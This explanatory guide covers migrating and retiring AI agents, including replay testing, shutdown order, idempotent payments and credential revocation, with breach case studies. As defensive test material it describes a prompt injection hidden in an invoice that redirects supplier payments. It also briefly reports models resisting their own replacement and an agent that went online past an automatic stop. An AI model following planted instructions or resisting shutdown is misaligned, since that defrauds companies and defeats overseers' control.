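An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To make documents searchable, a company computes and stores an embedding for each one. It then computes an embedding for each query and looks for the stored embeddings nearest to it. This works only if the same model, or a compatible one, produced both the document and query embeddings.

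Google shut down `text-embedding-004` on 14 January 2026, six weeks after announcing the shutdown. Customers kept their stored embeddings but could no longer compute matching ones for new queries. If a replacement model produces embeddings of a different length, the database will normally reject them. If the length is the same, searches still return results, but the results have little to do with the query. An invoice system that uses embeddings to spot duplicates could then miss a second copy of an old invoice, and the company could pay it twice.

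If the new model uses a different embedding space from the old one, operators need to recompute every stored embedding, which requires the original texts. They should build the new index beside the old one and compare the results of known searches before switching. Recomputing is not always necessary. According to Releasebot, when Google began routing requests for a preview embedding model to its finished version in November, it said that both used the same embedding space and that customers did not need to recompute anything.

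### Testing the replacement

Incompatible settings usually cause errors, so they are easier to find than changes in behaviour. The AI Wire's *Microsoft Foundry details six-phase process for migrating LLM models* (2026) summarises Microsoft guidance that a replacement can drop fields from structured output or reorder tool calls without raising error rates. Microsoft illustrates this with a fictional retailer and gives no figures for how often it happens, so operators have to measure the change on their own cases.

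A team can test the new model by **replaying recorded cases**, each of which contains the input, the data that the tools returned at the time and the correct result. For the invoice company, the correct result is the payment it finally approved, including any corrections staff made. The old model's output is a poor standard because the new model would fail whenever it corrected one of the old model's mistakes. Nagvekar recommends using a fixed set of typical, unusual and safety-sensitive cases and deciding the pass mark in advance. The sample code in Nagvekar's post grades answers already written into its dataset, so anyone who copies it has to add a step that collects the new model's answers.

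**The test needs to compare actions as well as text.** The sample code scores only the text, for relevance, grounding in the source material and content safety. The invoice company also needs to compare which tools each model called, in what order and with what values. A longer explanation of a payment does no harm, but a wrong account number is a failure even if the explanation is perfect. The new model may also request data that the old one never did, which the recordings won't contain, so the company also needs a test copy of its accounting system.

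**The company should repeat its refusal and prompt-injection tests**, because the new model may refuse legitimate work that the old one did, or agree to something the old one refused. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, such as a line in an invoice telling the agent that the supplier has a new bank account. The agent fails the test if it changes the account, whatever it writes about the instruction. Nagvekar's procedure doesn't mention prompt injection, so operators have to add this test. The company should also write new attacks, because the old ones are probably those that the previous model learned to resist or that the company has already defended against.

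**Both models should run in parallel.** The new agent processes live invoices beside the old one but can't change anything. The company should enforce this by giving the new agent a separate service account with read-only access, since a model may not follow an instruction to avoid making payments. The new agent also needs its own copy of the old agent's memory, so that it can't write errors into the live one. It shouldn't be able to mark messages in the live mailbox as read, because the old agent may then skip them.

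**Widening access in stages** helps because live work can reveal problems that a recorded test misses. In Microsoft's fictional example, the retailer sends the new model a small share of real traffic, discovers only then that it is too slow, and moves that part of its service back to the old model. The invoice company's weekly payment run is small enough to move all at once, so the company can widen permissions in stages instead of splitting traffic.

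| Dates | What the new model may do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 8–14 December | Process recorded cases in a test system | Staff compare results with approved payments |
| 15–28 December | Read live invoices and propose payments | Staff compare proposals with the old agent's payments |
| 29 December – 4 January | Prepare live payments as drafts | A person approves every payment |
| 5–18 January | Pay known accounts up to a set limit | A person approves everything else |
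| From 19 January | Pay known accounts up to a higher limit | A person approves the rest and checks a sample |

The company can return to Opus 4.5 until 21 January, so it needs to give the new model real permissions well before then. If it waits until the last day to allow payments without approval, any problem will appear after the old model has gone.

Microsoft tells customers with provisioned deployments to move their traffic, check that the old deployment receives no requests over the next 5 to 10 minutes, and then delete it. This check suits a service with constant traffic, but a system that runs weekly payments or files a quarterly tax return would normally send no requests in that time, even if it still used the old deployment.

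### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the new model processes 300 recorded invoices without a mistake. If its true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For any test with no mistakes, dividing three by the number of cases gives approximately this upper limit.

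The company processes 200 invoices a week, so a 1% failure rate would allow two errors a week, or about 100 a year.

| Independent cases with no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as | Errors at 200 invoices a week |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7% | 14 a week |
| 300 | 1% | 2 a week |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 every five weeks |
| 31,200 | 0.01% | 1 a year |

The company would need about 31,200 error-free cases, or three years of invoices, to show that the model makes no more than one error a year. One failure among the 300 would raise the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6%, or three errors a week.

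The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, and invoices often aren't. If the 300 come from 40 suppliers who each use one template, a model that misreads a template will probably misread every invoice from that supplier. The test is then closer to 40 cases than 300, and the failure rate could be as high as 7%. Adding invoices from other suppliers improves the test more than adding more from the same ones. Running the same invoice ten times shows whether the model answers consistently, but the ten runs still count as one independent case.

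For the tax job, the company has only four recorded runs on Opus 4.5, from January, April, July and October 2026. Even if all four replay cleanly, the failure rate could still be as high as 53%. Replaying them more carefully would not reduce that uncertainty, so someone who understands the tax return should check the January and April figures by hand.

These percentages don't apply to prompt injection. They describe ordinary invoices that arrive more or less at random, whereas an attacker chooses the text and can reuse whatever works. Even after a test with no failures and several months without an incident, the company should keep requiring a person to confirm any change to a supplier's bank details by calling a phone number already on file.

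## Stopping scheduled and long-running agents

After Claude Opus 5.5 takes over the invoice company's payments, the company still has to shut down the old agent, because the agent's schedules and mailbox access remain active after Opus 4.5 is retired.

### What keeps an agent going

Whether an agent keeps running after its model retires depends on the platform. According to *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, from the office automation service Make, automations that used Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail each time they ran after that date. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, agents usually keep running. Microsoft began moving agents there from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 on 30 May 2026, according to a notice reposted in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

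Disabling a model may not stop the agents built on it. When Microsoft added Claude models to Copilot Studio, it said that if an administrator disabled the Claude models, agents using them would automatically switch to GPT-4o. An administrator who disabled a model because an agent was misbehaving would have left that agent running on GPT-4o.

Several other parts can keep an agent working or start it again:

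| Part | What it can still do | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | Start the agent at the next scheduled time | Pause the schedule |
| Webhook | Start the agent when another program reports an event, such as a new email | Remove it in the program that sends it |
| Queue | Hold waiting tasks and deliver them later | Refuse new tasks, then empty or reassign the rest |
| Sub-agent, started by the main agent to do part of a task | Continue its part of the work | Find it and stop it separately |
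| Hosted sandbox, an isolated workspace on the provider's computers | Keep files and running programs | Save the files, then delete the session |
| Fallback model | Answer when the main model fails | Remove it from the settings |

Closing a window doesn't necessarily stop an agent. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a session started from the "agent view" keeps running after the user closes that view.

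On Anthropic's hosted platform, the spending cap on a scheduled agent applies to each run separately. A forgotten weekly agent with a $20 cap could therefore spend about $1,040 a year.

### The order of work

For a planned retirement, this order leaves the fewest loose ends:

1. **Name an owner.** Somebody has to decide which tasks may finish and answer for the ones that don't. AWS recommends four stages for every agent (active, under review, deprecated and decommissioned), with the owner's duties defined at each.
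2. **Block new triggers.** Otherwise new tasks keep arriving while staff deal with the old ones.
3. **Let safe tasks finish, or hand them to a person.** A task is safe to finish if the company still wants the result and the agent can complete it before the model retires.
4. **Cancel the rest.**
5. **Reconcile half-completed actions.** Staff compare the agent's records with those of the systems it changed, which is only reliable once the agent has stopped changing them.
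6. **Save the logs and any memory worth keeping.** Deleting the agent's sessions first can destroy both the evidence and the files.
7. **Disable the schedule permanently.** Until now a pause is better, because the company can resume the old agent if its replacement fails.
8. **Remove the code,** along with its settings and fallbacks, so that nobody can start it by accident.

The agent needs its credentials until step 4, so the company revokes them after that. Vaughan's *Agent Decommissioning and Retirement* puts revocation before blocking triggers and has no step for tasks in progress. That order makes sense in an emergency, but it can do harm in a planned retirement. If the company revokes the service account after the agent sends a payment but before the agent records it, the books will show a paid invoice as unpaid.

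Platforms differ in what a pause does. On Anthropic's hosted platform, pausing a schedule stops future scheduled runs, but sessions in progress continue and people can still start a run by hand. The platform doesn't make up missed runs after a pause. According to its *CronJob* documentation, Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running software across many machines, starts missed jobs immediately when the operator lifts a suspension, unless the schedule has a deadline for late starts.

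If the company pauses the weekly payment run, pays that week's invoices by hand and then resumes the schedule, the agent won't run on Anthropic's platform until the following week. On Kubernetes, it could start at once and try to pay the same invoices again.

Anthropic can start a scheduled run up to nine minutes late to spread the load on its computers, so someone who checks for running sessions at the scheduled time may see none.

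The invoice agent handles both payments and the quarterly tax job. If the company buys an invoicing product for the payments and archives the old agent on Anthropic's platform, archiving the agent also archives its schedules, including the one for the tax job. The platform doesn't record a failed run when this happens, so an alert for failed runs won't go off in April. It does send a webhook event when someone archives a schedule, and the company can set an alert on that. Before archiving any agent, the owner should list everything scheduled to use it.

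Operators have to save any files they need before deleting a session because, according to Anthropic's *Session operations*, deletion permanently removes the session's record, its sandbox and any files it produced. An output file can take a few seconds to appear in the session's list after the agent goes idle, so a script that downloads and deletes immediately could lose the last one. Deletion doesn't remove memory stores or vaults, so someone should check the memory for old mistakes before a successor uses it.

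### Finishing or stopping at once

Temporal's software runs long, multi-step programs and lets customers either cancel or terminate them. Temporal's *Cancellation and termination* describes cancellation as a request to the program, which can then undo steps or notify other systems before closing. Termination closes the program immediately, without letting it clean up. Temporal's *Cancellation* recommends cancelling in most cases and terminating only a program that is stuck.

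A cancellation request reaches a long step only when that step sends a heartbeat, a regular signal that it is still working. A step that never sends one runs to the end, so staff could cancel a payment run, see the request in the log and still have a batch of payments go out a minute later. The agent's developer has to add heartbeats to long steps and write the cleanup code.

In a planned retirement there is time for all this, and it is usually better to let a run finish than to stop it partway. The invoice company can let the last payment run end and pause the schedule before the next one.

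A suspected compromise reverses the priorities. If an invoice contained hidden instructions and the agent is now paying an attacker, preventing another fraudulent payment matters much more than avoiding 80 late ones. The company should first cut off the agent's access to the accounting system, then ask the payment service to hold anything not yet sent, and then terminate the agent. It shouldn't give the agent time to clean up, because the cleanup may also follow the attacker's instructions. It should keep the session and its files, because an investigator will need them to work out which invoice contained the instructions and which payments to recall.

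An emergency stop also shouldn't need the agent's cooperation. On Anthropic's platform, an interrupt stops a session's current activity but doesn't end an open "workflow run", which can continue while the session appears idle. Anthropic advises customers either to message the agent and ask it to stop its runs, or to wait for the runs to end. That is reasonable for a planned shutdown but too weak for an emergency, because a confused or hijacked agent may ignore the message, and models have reportedly resisted their own replacement in some tests. Blocking the agent's access to the company's systems works whatever the model does.

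### A payment run stopped halfway

Suppose the company's server fails during a run of 200 invoices. The agent records each payment in the accounting system, sends it through a payment service and then adds the service's confirmation to the record. It records payments faster than it sends them, so it leaves invoices in four different states:

| State | Invoices | Company's books | Payment service | What staff should do |
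|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 120 | Recorded, with confirmation | Paid | Nothing |
| Sent, no reply received | 3 | Recorded, no confirmation | Perhaps paid | Look up each payment |
| Recorded only | 37 | Recorded, no confirmation | No request | Pay |
| Not started | 40 | Nothing | No request | Pay |

The company's books list 40 payments but don't show which three the agent sent without getting a reply and which 37 it only recorded. If staff assume that all 40 went through, at least 37 suppliers don't get their money. If they assume that none did and pay all 40, they may pay up to three suppliers twice. Restoring the connection doesn't show which payments went through, as *Advanced error handling*, from the payments company Stripe, explains. Staff have to compare the books with the payment service's records.

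An idempotency key, a unique identifier that a program attaches to a payment request, makes it safe to retry the request soon after a failure. The payment service saves the result under the key. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the saved result without making another payment. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* covers the case in which a payment succeeds but the reply gets lost.

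The identifier has to stay the same for every attempt to pay the same invoice, or the service will treat each retry as a new payment. The program can build it from the supplier's number and the invoice number. Random identifiers, which several payment companies recommend, also work if the program saves each one beside its invoice before sending the payment. Ordinary code should create the identifier, because a model might write it differently on a retry.

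This protection expires, sometimes quickly:

- Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of 30 minutes.
- Stripe may remove identifiers once they are at least 24 hours old.
- Lead Bank keeps them valid for 48 hours.

The next weekly run comes after all three windows have closed. If the agent then repeats an old request with its old identifier, a service such as Stripe will treat it as new and pay again. Stripe advises retrying for up to 24 hours, then stopping to reconcile. The company also needs its own permanent check, such as a rule in the accounting system that refuses a second payment for the same supplier and invoice number. That rule has to cover both the old agent and its replacement.

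The same check helps with ordinary schedules. Kubernetes can occasionally create two jobs for one scheduled time, and its documentation says jobs should be safe to run twice.

### Knight Capital's old code

There don't seem to be any public reports from 2025 or 2026 of a company discovering that an AI agent it thought it had retired was still running. Vaughan blames many security incidents on "ghost agents" that keep their access after retirement, but gives no example. The nearest documented case happened during training. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an automatic stop failed and staff ended the run by hand.

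The best-documented case of retired software running again is from 2012 and didn't involve AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated it, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened.

Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The router contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

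In July 2012, Knight installed new code meant to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the reused flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its counter no longer worked. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

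From about 8:01 that morning, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

Staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. The old Power Peg code was still on those servers, and they began malfunctioning in the same way. Knight stayed connected to the market throughout. The SEC found that Knight's technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

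Much of this applies to agents. Knight's unused function was harmless for nine years, then became dangerous when something else changed. This is the main reason to remove an old agent's code after disabling its schedule. Reusing an old trigger is risky for the same reason. If the invoice company gives a new agent the old one's webhook address or queue, any server that missed the update will start the old agent. Someone other than the person who removed the code should check every machine. Before rolling back an update, staff need to know what the earlier version will do if it starts now.

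Retired agents also differ from Power Peg in important ways. Power Peg was complete and ran on Knight's own servers, whereas an agent whose model has been retired will normally fail. It becomes comparable to Power Peg when a fallback, redirection or automatic upgrade supplies another model. An agent that pays 200 invoices a week can't lose $10 million a minute, as Knight did, but it could make smaller mistakes for months before anyone noticed. Knight's failure also began with a botched installation, so it shows what old code can do but is little evidence of how often retired agents start running again.

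### When the host closes the agent product

Providers sometimes retire an agent tool while the model is still available. OpenAI launched Agent Builder, a visual tool for designing agents, on 6 October 2025 (OpenAI, *Introducing AgentKit*, 2025). It announced the tool's shutdown on 3 June 2026 and gave customers 180 days to move before closing it on 30 November.

OpenAI's *Migrate from Agent Builder* offers two main routes. Customers can run exported code in their own applications with the Agents SDK, OpenAI's programming library for agents, or recreate the agent in ChatGPT as a Workspace Agent, which requires a Business, Enterprise or Edu account. OpenAI warns that workflows that depend on fixed, predictable steps may not transfer faithfully to a Workspace Agent, so exported code is the better choice for an agent that makes payments.

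Neither route moves everything, so customers have to check triggers, tools, logins and permissions again. OpenAI also tells those using code to test whether a rejected action had any side effects. For an invoice agent, that means refusing a payment and then confirming that no money moved.

Some customers also had to find somewhere to run the agent, because in one common setup OpenAI had hosted the program behind the customer's chat window. In the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, developers compared the servers they had built to replace it. One took about three seconds to start from idle on AWS, and another took just under 20 seconds on IBM's cloud, which its developer considered far too long.

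One participant warned that customers could export their workflows only while the Agent Builder dashboard was still up. Anyone who missed the deadline now has to rebuild the agent from notes and old tests. On the same day, OpenAI also closed Evals, its testing service, and its store of reusable prompts. Customers who had moved prompts from Agent Builder into that store would have had to move them again, and those who kept test cases in Evals had to export those too.

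Other hosts have given less notice. Flowise, an open-source agent builder owned by Workday, announced its closure on 29 July 2026 and reached its end of life 33 days later, according to StackOne's *AI Agent Builder Sunset*. That is about half of Anthropic's minimum notice for retiring a model, and moving an agent takes more work than changing a model name. Operators who use a hosted builder should export the workflow after every significant change and store the copy, prompts and test cases somewhere the host doesn't control.

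## Revoking API keys, service accounts and OAuth access

By 22 January 2027, the invoice company has blocked the old agent's triggers and let its last tasks finish. Five of the agent's credentials still work: API keys for Anthropic and OpenAI, a key for the payment service, a service account in the accounting system and an OAuth grant for the mailbox. A thief could use the service account to change a supplier's bank details without going through the agent.

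### How credentials outlive their use

The expiry options for an Anthropic API key include three hours, 30 days and "Never", according to Anthropic's *Authentication*. Customers can't change their choice later.

According to Anthropic's *Admin API*, a service account's key works until someone archives the account, even if the person who created the key has left. Older workspace keys also keep working after their creator leaves. An unattended program should use a service account, since a personal key would fail when its owner left, but this means that staff changes will never end the program's access.

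An OAuth grant usually produces two tokens. The access token gives the program access to the mailbox and soon expires. The refresh token lets the program get another access token without asking the user again, according to Google's OAuth guide. An employee who approved the invoice agent once in 2025 may have given it access that still works in 2027. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026) notes that the OAuth 2.0 standard doesn't specify when refresh tokens expire and describes them only as "typically long-lasting".

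Each service therefore makes its own rule. An older version of Google's documentation, quoted by a user in the forum thread *Refresh Token for Project revoked after certain period*, lists six months without use among the reasons a token might stop working. A forgotten agent may never reach that limit. If it runs weekly and collects new mail before calling the retired model, each run uses the refresh token before failing, so the token is never idle for more than a week.

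Service accounts last longer still, because they don't depend on a user. Google tells developers not to run long server jobs on a person's credentials, since a company can require its staff to sign in again every few hours and the job can't do that. A service account avoids this interruption, but it has no user password to change or user consent to withdraw. Its roles, which are its permissions within a system, can also remain after someone deletes its keys, and any new key will then have the same access.

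Copies of credentials make this cleanup harder. Programs often read their credentials from environment variables, which are settings the host supplies when a program starts. Other copies may be in vaults, build systems, laptops and logs. Google advises against putting tokens in web addresses because the addresses can end up in log files. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, reports in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) that it found 24,008 different secrets in configuration files for MCP, a standard way of connecting models to tools.

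### Deleting and revoking

An agent's key still works after someone deletes the agent's program or a file containing the key, because neither deletion revokes the key at the service that accepts it. People who retire an agent often delete one or the other and assume that this ends its access.

| Action | What it ends | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the application | The program that used the secret | The secret, from any other computer |
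| Delete a stored copy | Access to the secret from that place | The secret, for anyone with another copy |
| Revoke the secret at the service that accepts it | Access with that secret | Any other secret for the same account |

Only revoking a credential ends the access it gives. Google's *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation* (2016) defines a revoked token as one that produces an error whenever a program tries to use it.

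tianpan.co's *Credentials Residue* describes how the mistake comes to light. Six months after a team retires a meeting summariser, an auditor asks why an unfamiliar application can still read the company's Google Workspace. Engineers search the code for its name and find nothing, because they deleted the code. The post estimates that deleting an agent's code removes about a fifth of what the agent created. It offers no data for that figure, but the list of leftovers is useful: vendor consoles, cloud roles, database permissions and tool registries, none of which a code search covers.

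Some services offer reversible revocation. In the Claude Console, an administrator can disable a key and later re-enable it, but deleting a key is permanent. Disabling is better when someone might still need the key, and deletion is better when someone might have stolen it.

### Context AI and Vercel

In April 2026, Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, disclosed that an attacker had read some of its customers' environment variables. The attacker got in through an AI product that Vercel had never bought. Context AI's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026) covers the beginning of the breach, and Vercel (2026) covers the rest.

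1. In June 2025, Context AI launched an office product whose agents could write documents and, with the user's permission, act in the user's other applications.
2. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's own settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access to its Google Workspace.
3. In March 2026, Context AI found an intruder in its AWS environment. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, told one customer it had identified as affected and closed the environment, which ended the consumer product.
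4. The intruder had probably already stolen OAuth tokens belonging to some of the product's users, and used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace.
5. The attacker took over the employee's Google account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account.
6. From there, the attacker reached Vercel's internal systems, then listed and decrypted environment variables that customers hadn't marked as "sensitive".

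Context AI says the theft happened before it shut down the servers, so the attacker broke into a product that was still running. Shutting down the servers couldn't cancel the tokens by itself, because Google accepts or refuses them. A company that closes a product like this should also revoke every user's grant, which would make any stolen tokens useless. Context AI doesn't say when the attacker first used the Vercel token, so it isn't clear whether revoking the grants in March would have prevented the Vercel breach.

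The employee or Vercel's administrators could also have ended the grant, because Google lets both users and administrators withdraw an application's access, but they would have had to know about it first. Vercel wasn't a Context AI customer, so searching its contracts and invoices wouldn't have turned up the product. The list of connected applications in Google's admin console is a better place to look. After the breach, Vercel published the application's identifier and asked every Google Workspace administrator to check for it. It estimated that the product had hundreds of users across many organisations.

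Vercel told customers to replace any secret they hadn't marked as sensitive, and warned that deleting a project or even their whole account wouldn't be enough. They had to rotate the secrets first, by issuing new ones and revoking the old. The order also matters because the project's settings may be the only list of the secrets it used, so a customer who deletes the project first may no longer know what to revoke.

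An abandoned trial project on Vercel faced the same risk as a paying customer's busy website if it still held working keys. This makes hosts of AI applications attractive targets. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and applications, which found in 2024 that an intruder had accessed secrets stored for its hosted applications. Hugging Face advised users to replace their secrets, although its disclosure doesn't establish that the intruder took or used every one.

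### Microsoft's old test account

Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the US and UK governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke into Microsoft's corporate email through an old test system. The attack began in 2023, and Microsoft detected it on 12 January 2024.

Microsoft groups users and applications into separate areas called tenants. The attackers started in a test tenant, where they tried common passwords on a small number of accounts. They made few attempts and sent them through home internet connections so that the traffic looked ordinary. One password worked, on an old account without multifactor authentication, which asks for proof of identity besides the password.

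In the same tenant, the attackers found an old test OAuth application with extensive access to Microsoft's corporate tenant. They took control of it, created more applications and set up a new corporate user to approve them. Then they used the test application to give the new ones a role with access to mailboxes, which they used to read employees' email.

In *Microsoft Breach*, Robbins (2024) fills in some of the steps that Microsoft left out and marks them as inference. Robbins thinks the attackers took control of the test application by adding their own credential to it. That would have let them into the corporate tenant, because an application registered in one tenant can have a matching identity in another, and a credential added in the first also works in the second. Given what the application did next, Robbins concludes that it very likely had the equivalent of full administrator rights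 over the corporate tenant.

If Robbins is right about the added credential, revoking all of the application's existing secrets wouldn't have stopped the attack. To stop it, Microsoft had to remove the application's identity from the corporate tenant, or at least its permissions there. Similarly, if a company deletes the keys of a retired agent's service account but leaves the account in place, the account keeps its roles, and anyone who manages to create a new key can use them.

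The old tenant lacked multifactor authentication because nobody had applied Microsoft's newer rules to it. Microsoft says its current rules would require multifactor authentication if the same team set up that tenant today. An agent built in 2024 may likewise have a key with no expiry date, even if the company has since limited how long every new key lasts.

People tend to leave test versions of agents off the list of things to retire. The invoice company's December trial left behind a test accounting system, a read-only service account and probably a few temporary keys. Each of these needs an owner and an end date as much as the production agent does.

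Companies that use Microsoft's identity system can look for applications like the one in this breach. Robbins recommends listing every application with powerful permissions and comparing each one's `appOwnerOrganizationId` with the company's tenant identifier. If the two differ, another tenant controls the application's credentials. Many such applications are legitimate vendor software, so the company has to find out what each one does before removing it.

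Security specialists call failures like these improper offboarding, which means leaving a program's account or credentials active when no one needs them any more. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, ranked it first among ten risks to "non-human identities" in 2025, according to *OWASP NHI Top 10* by Astrix, a company that sells software for managing such accounts. Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Non-Human Identities Top 10* names Midnight Blizzard among the incidents that OWASP cited as reasons for the list. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Decommissioning Orphaned and Stale Non Human Identities* adds a breach at Cloudflare, in which attackers used credentials that the company should have removed.

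### Salesloft Drift, where the tokens were in use

In 2025, attackers stole tokens from Salesloft, whose Drift product puts an AI chat agent on companies' websites. Drift was an active product, and its connections to customers' other systems needed those tokens to work. Writers on forgotten credentials nevertheless often cite the theft, and Kolhe (2026), who works for the identity software company Okta, describes the tokens in *AI Security* as "quietly forgotten".

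According to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, intruders were in Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens that connected Drift to services such as Salesforce. From 8 to 18 August, they used the tokens to copy customers' Salesforce records. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token on 20 August.

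The Drift breach is good evidence that long-lived tokens are dangerous, but weak evidence about retirement. It does suggest that a customer that had stopped using Drift without revoking its access could have been exposed too, because the thieves would still have had a working token.

Support records can also contain copies of keys. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers searched the stolen records for passwords, AWS keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. People paste credentials into support requests when something isn't working, and the requests stay on file after the problem is solved. Before retiring an agent, the company should search its support records, as well as its code, for the agent's keys.

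### How long leaked keys keep working

The best independent measurement covers keys that companies accidentally published on their own websites. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched a September 2025 archive of about 10 million websites for strings that looked like credentials. They tested candidates for 14 services by sending each service a harmless request, and found 1,748 that worked, including 181 OpenAI keys. They then looked for these keys in older copies of the same pages, going back up to five years.

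The working keys had been public for an average of 12 months. The researchers counted only keys that still worked in September 2025, so they missed any that owners had revoked quickly, which makes the average too high for leaked keys in general. The average could also understate how long the counted keys stay exposed in total, because all of them still worked when the measurement ended and the researchers couldn't see further back than five years.

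The researchers then emailed the owners and checked the keys every day for two weeks, and once more after about six months.

| | Before the emails | After 14 days | After 172 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys visible on websites | 1,405 | 706 | 1,019 |
| Keys that still worked | 1,175 | 865 | 660 |

Within two weeks, owners had removed half of the keys from their websites but revoked only about a quarter. The unrevoked keys still worked for anyone who had copied them earlier or could find an archived version of the page. Nearly six months after the warning, 56% of the keys still worked, and the number visible on websites had risen again, which the researchers attributed to accidents. Build tools had copied many of the keys from developers' settings into the finished pages, so an owner who only edits the page may publish the key again with the next update.

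The vendor GitGuardian reports even longer lives for secrets it found in public code on GitHub. When it retested a set of secrets that had worked in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% in January 2026. If owners kept revoking them at that rate, half of the remaining secrets would still work seven years later, though two tests are too few for a reliable forecast.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* points out that GitGuardian's figures are a vendor's measurement, not a census, because they depend on what its software can detect and how it counts duplicates. The two sets of figures also come from different places, so they shouldn't be averaged. In both, most owners leave a leaked key working for a long time, and in Demir's study they do so even after somebody tells them about the leak.

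Both measure leaked keys, which outsiders can easily find. A retired agent's keys are normally private, and there doesn't seem to be an independent measurement of how long those last. Kolhe says credentials last an average of 47 days after they are no longer needed and credits OWASP, but gives no method, so the figure isn't safe to rely on. Unused private keys might well last longer than leaked ones, since outsiders are unlikely to find and report them.

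The reasons teams leave keys active matter when planning a retirement. GitGuardian says teams fear causing an outage because they don't know what will break if they replace a key. Demir and colleagues suggest that some owners think removing the key from the page is enough, and that others use one key for several purposes and would have to update every use. Giving each agent its own credentials avoids this last problem. tianpan.co recommends putting the agent's identifier in each credential's name or label, so that teams can search for the ones to revoke.

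### The revocation order for the invoice agent

The company keeps Opus 4.5 available for rollback until 21 January, so it can't revoke all of the old agent's access when the new agent takes over payments on 29 December. That day, it can remove the old service account's permission to enter payments but keep its read access, so the old agent can't pay an invoice that the new one has already paid. If the company rolls back, it can restore the permission.

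On 22 January, the company has nothing left to roll back to. It should first revoke the credentials that can move money, then those that expose private data, and later the model keys.

| Order | Credential | Action | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payment service key | Revoke it | Does the new agent use the same key? |
| 2 | Accounting service account | Remove its roles, revoke its keys, then delete the account | Do any reports or backups sign in with it? |
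| 3 | Mailbox grant | Have the employee or an administrator withdraw it | Does the new agent use the same application and the same employee's approval? |
| 4 | OpenAI key | Revoke it | Does the replacement classifier, or anything else, use it? |
| 5 | Claude key | Disable it, then delete it after 5 April | Which programs still send requests with it? |
| 6 | Accounts and keys from the December trial | Revoke and delete them | Did the new agent keep any of them? |
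| 7 | Stored copies of all of these | Delete them from vaults, environment variables, scripts and laptops | Has the company revoked the original? |

Deleting the copies comes last because a copy in an old script shows that the script used the key, and the company can use that copy to confirm that the key now fails. Leftover copies are no longer dangerous once the company has revoked the key.

If the old and new agents use the same registered application to read the mailbox, and the same employee approved both, withdrawing the application's access may cut off the new agent as well. The company should register the new agent separately, get approval for it and check that it can read the mail before withdrawing the old grant. If the employee has left, an administrator has to withdraw the grant.

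Shared keys are the most likely cause of an outage. If the website's support chatbot also uses the old agent's Claude key, the chatbot will stop working when the company deletes that key on 22 January. Anthropic's steps for replacing an old workspace key also work here. The company can create a service account for the chatbot, create a key for that account, install the new key wherever the chatbot reads the old one, and delete the old key after confirming that requests succeed.

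That procedure protects the programs the company knows about. To find the others, the company can move the chatbot first and then check the old key's usage report for remaining requests. The tax job might not appear there until 5 April, so in the table the company disables the Claude key in January and deletes it in April. A thief can't use a disabled key, and if the tax job needs it, an administrator can enable it again within minutes while someone installs a new one. The company shouldn't leave the key disabled indefinitely, because anyone with the right permission could re-enable it.

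If the company thinks somebody has stolen a key, it should revoke the key at once, even though this will take the chatbot down, because an hour's outage does much less harm than letting a stranger use the account for an hour.

The person responsible should also write down what the company revoked, what it kept and why. tianpan.co suggests adding the name of whoever approved the list. If an auditor asks about an unfamiliar account a year later, the record can show whether someone kept it on purpose.

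### Short-lived credentials

A credential that expires after an hour would have been much less useful to the thieves in most of these cases. Operators have been able to use such credentials with all of the Claude API since 17 June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026).

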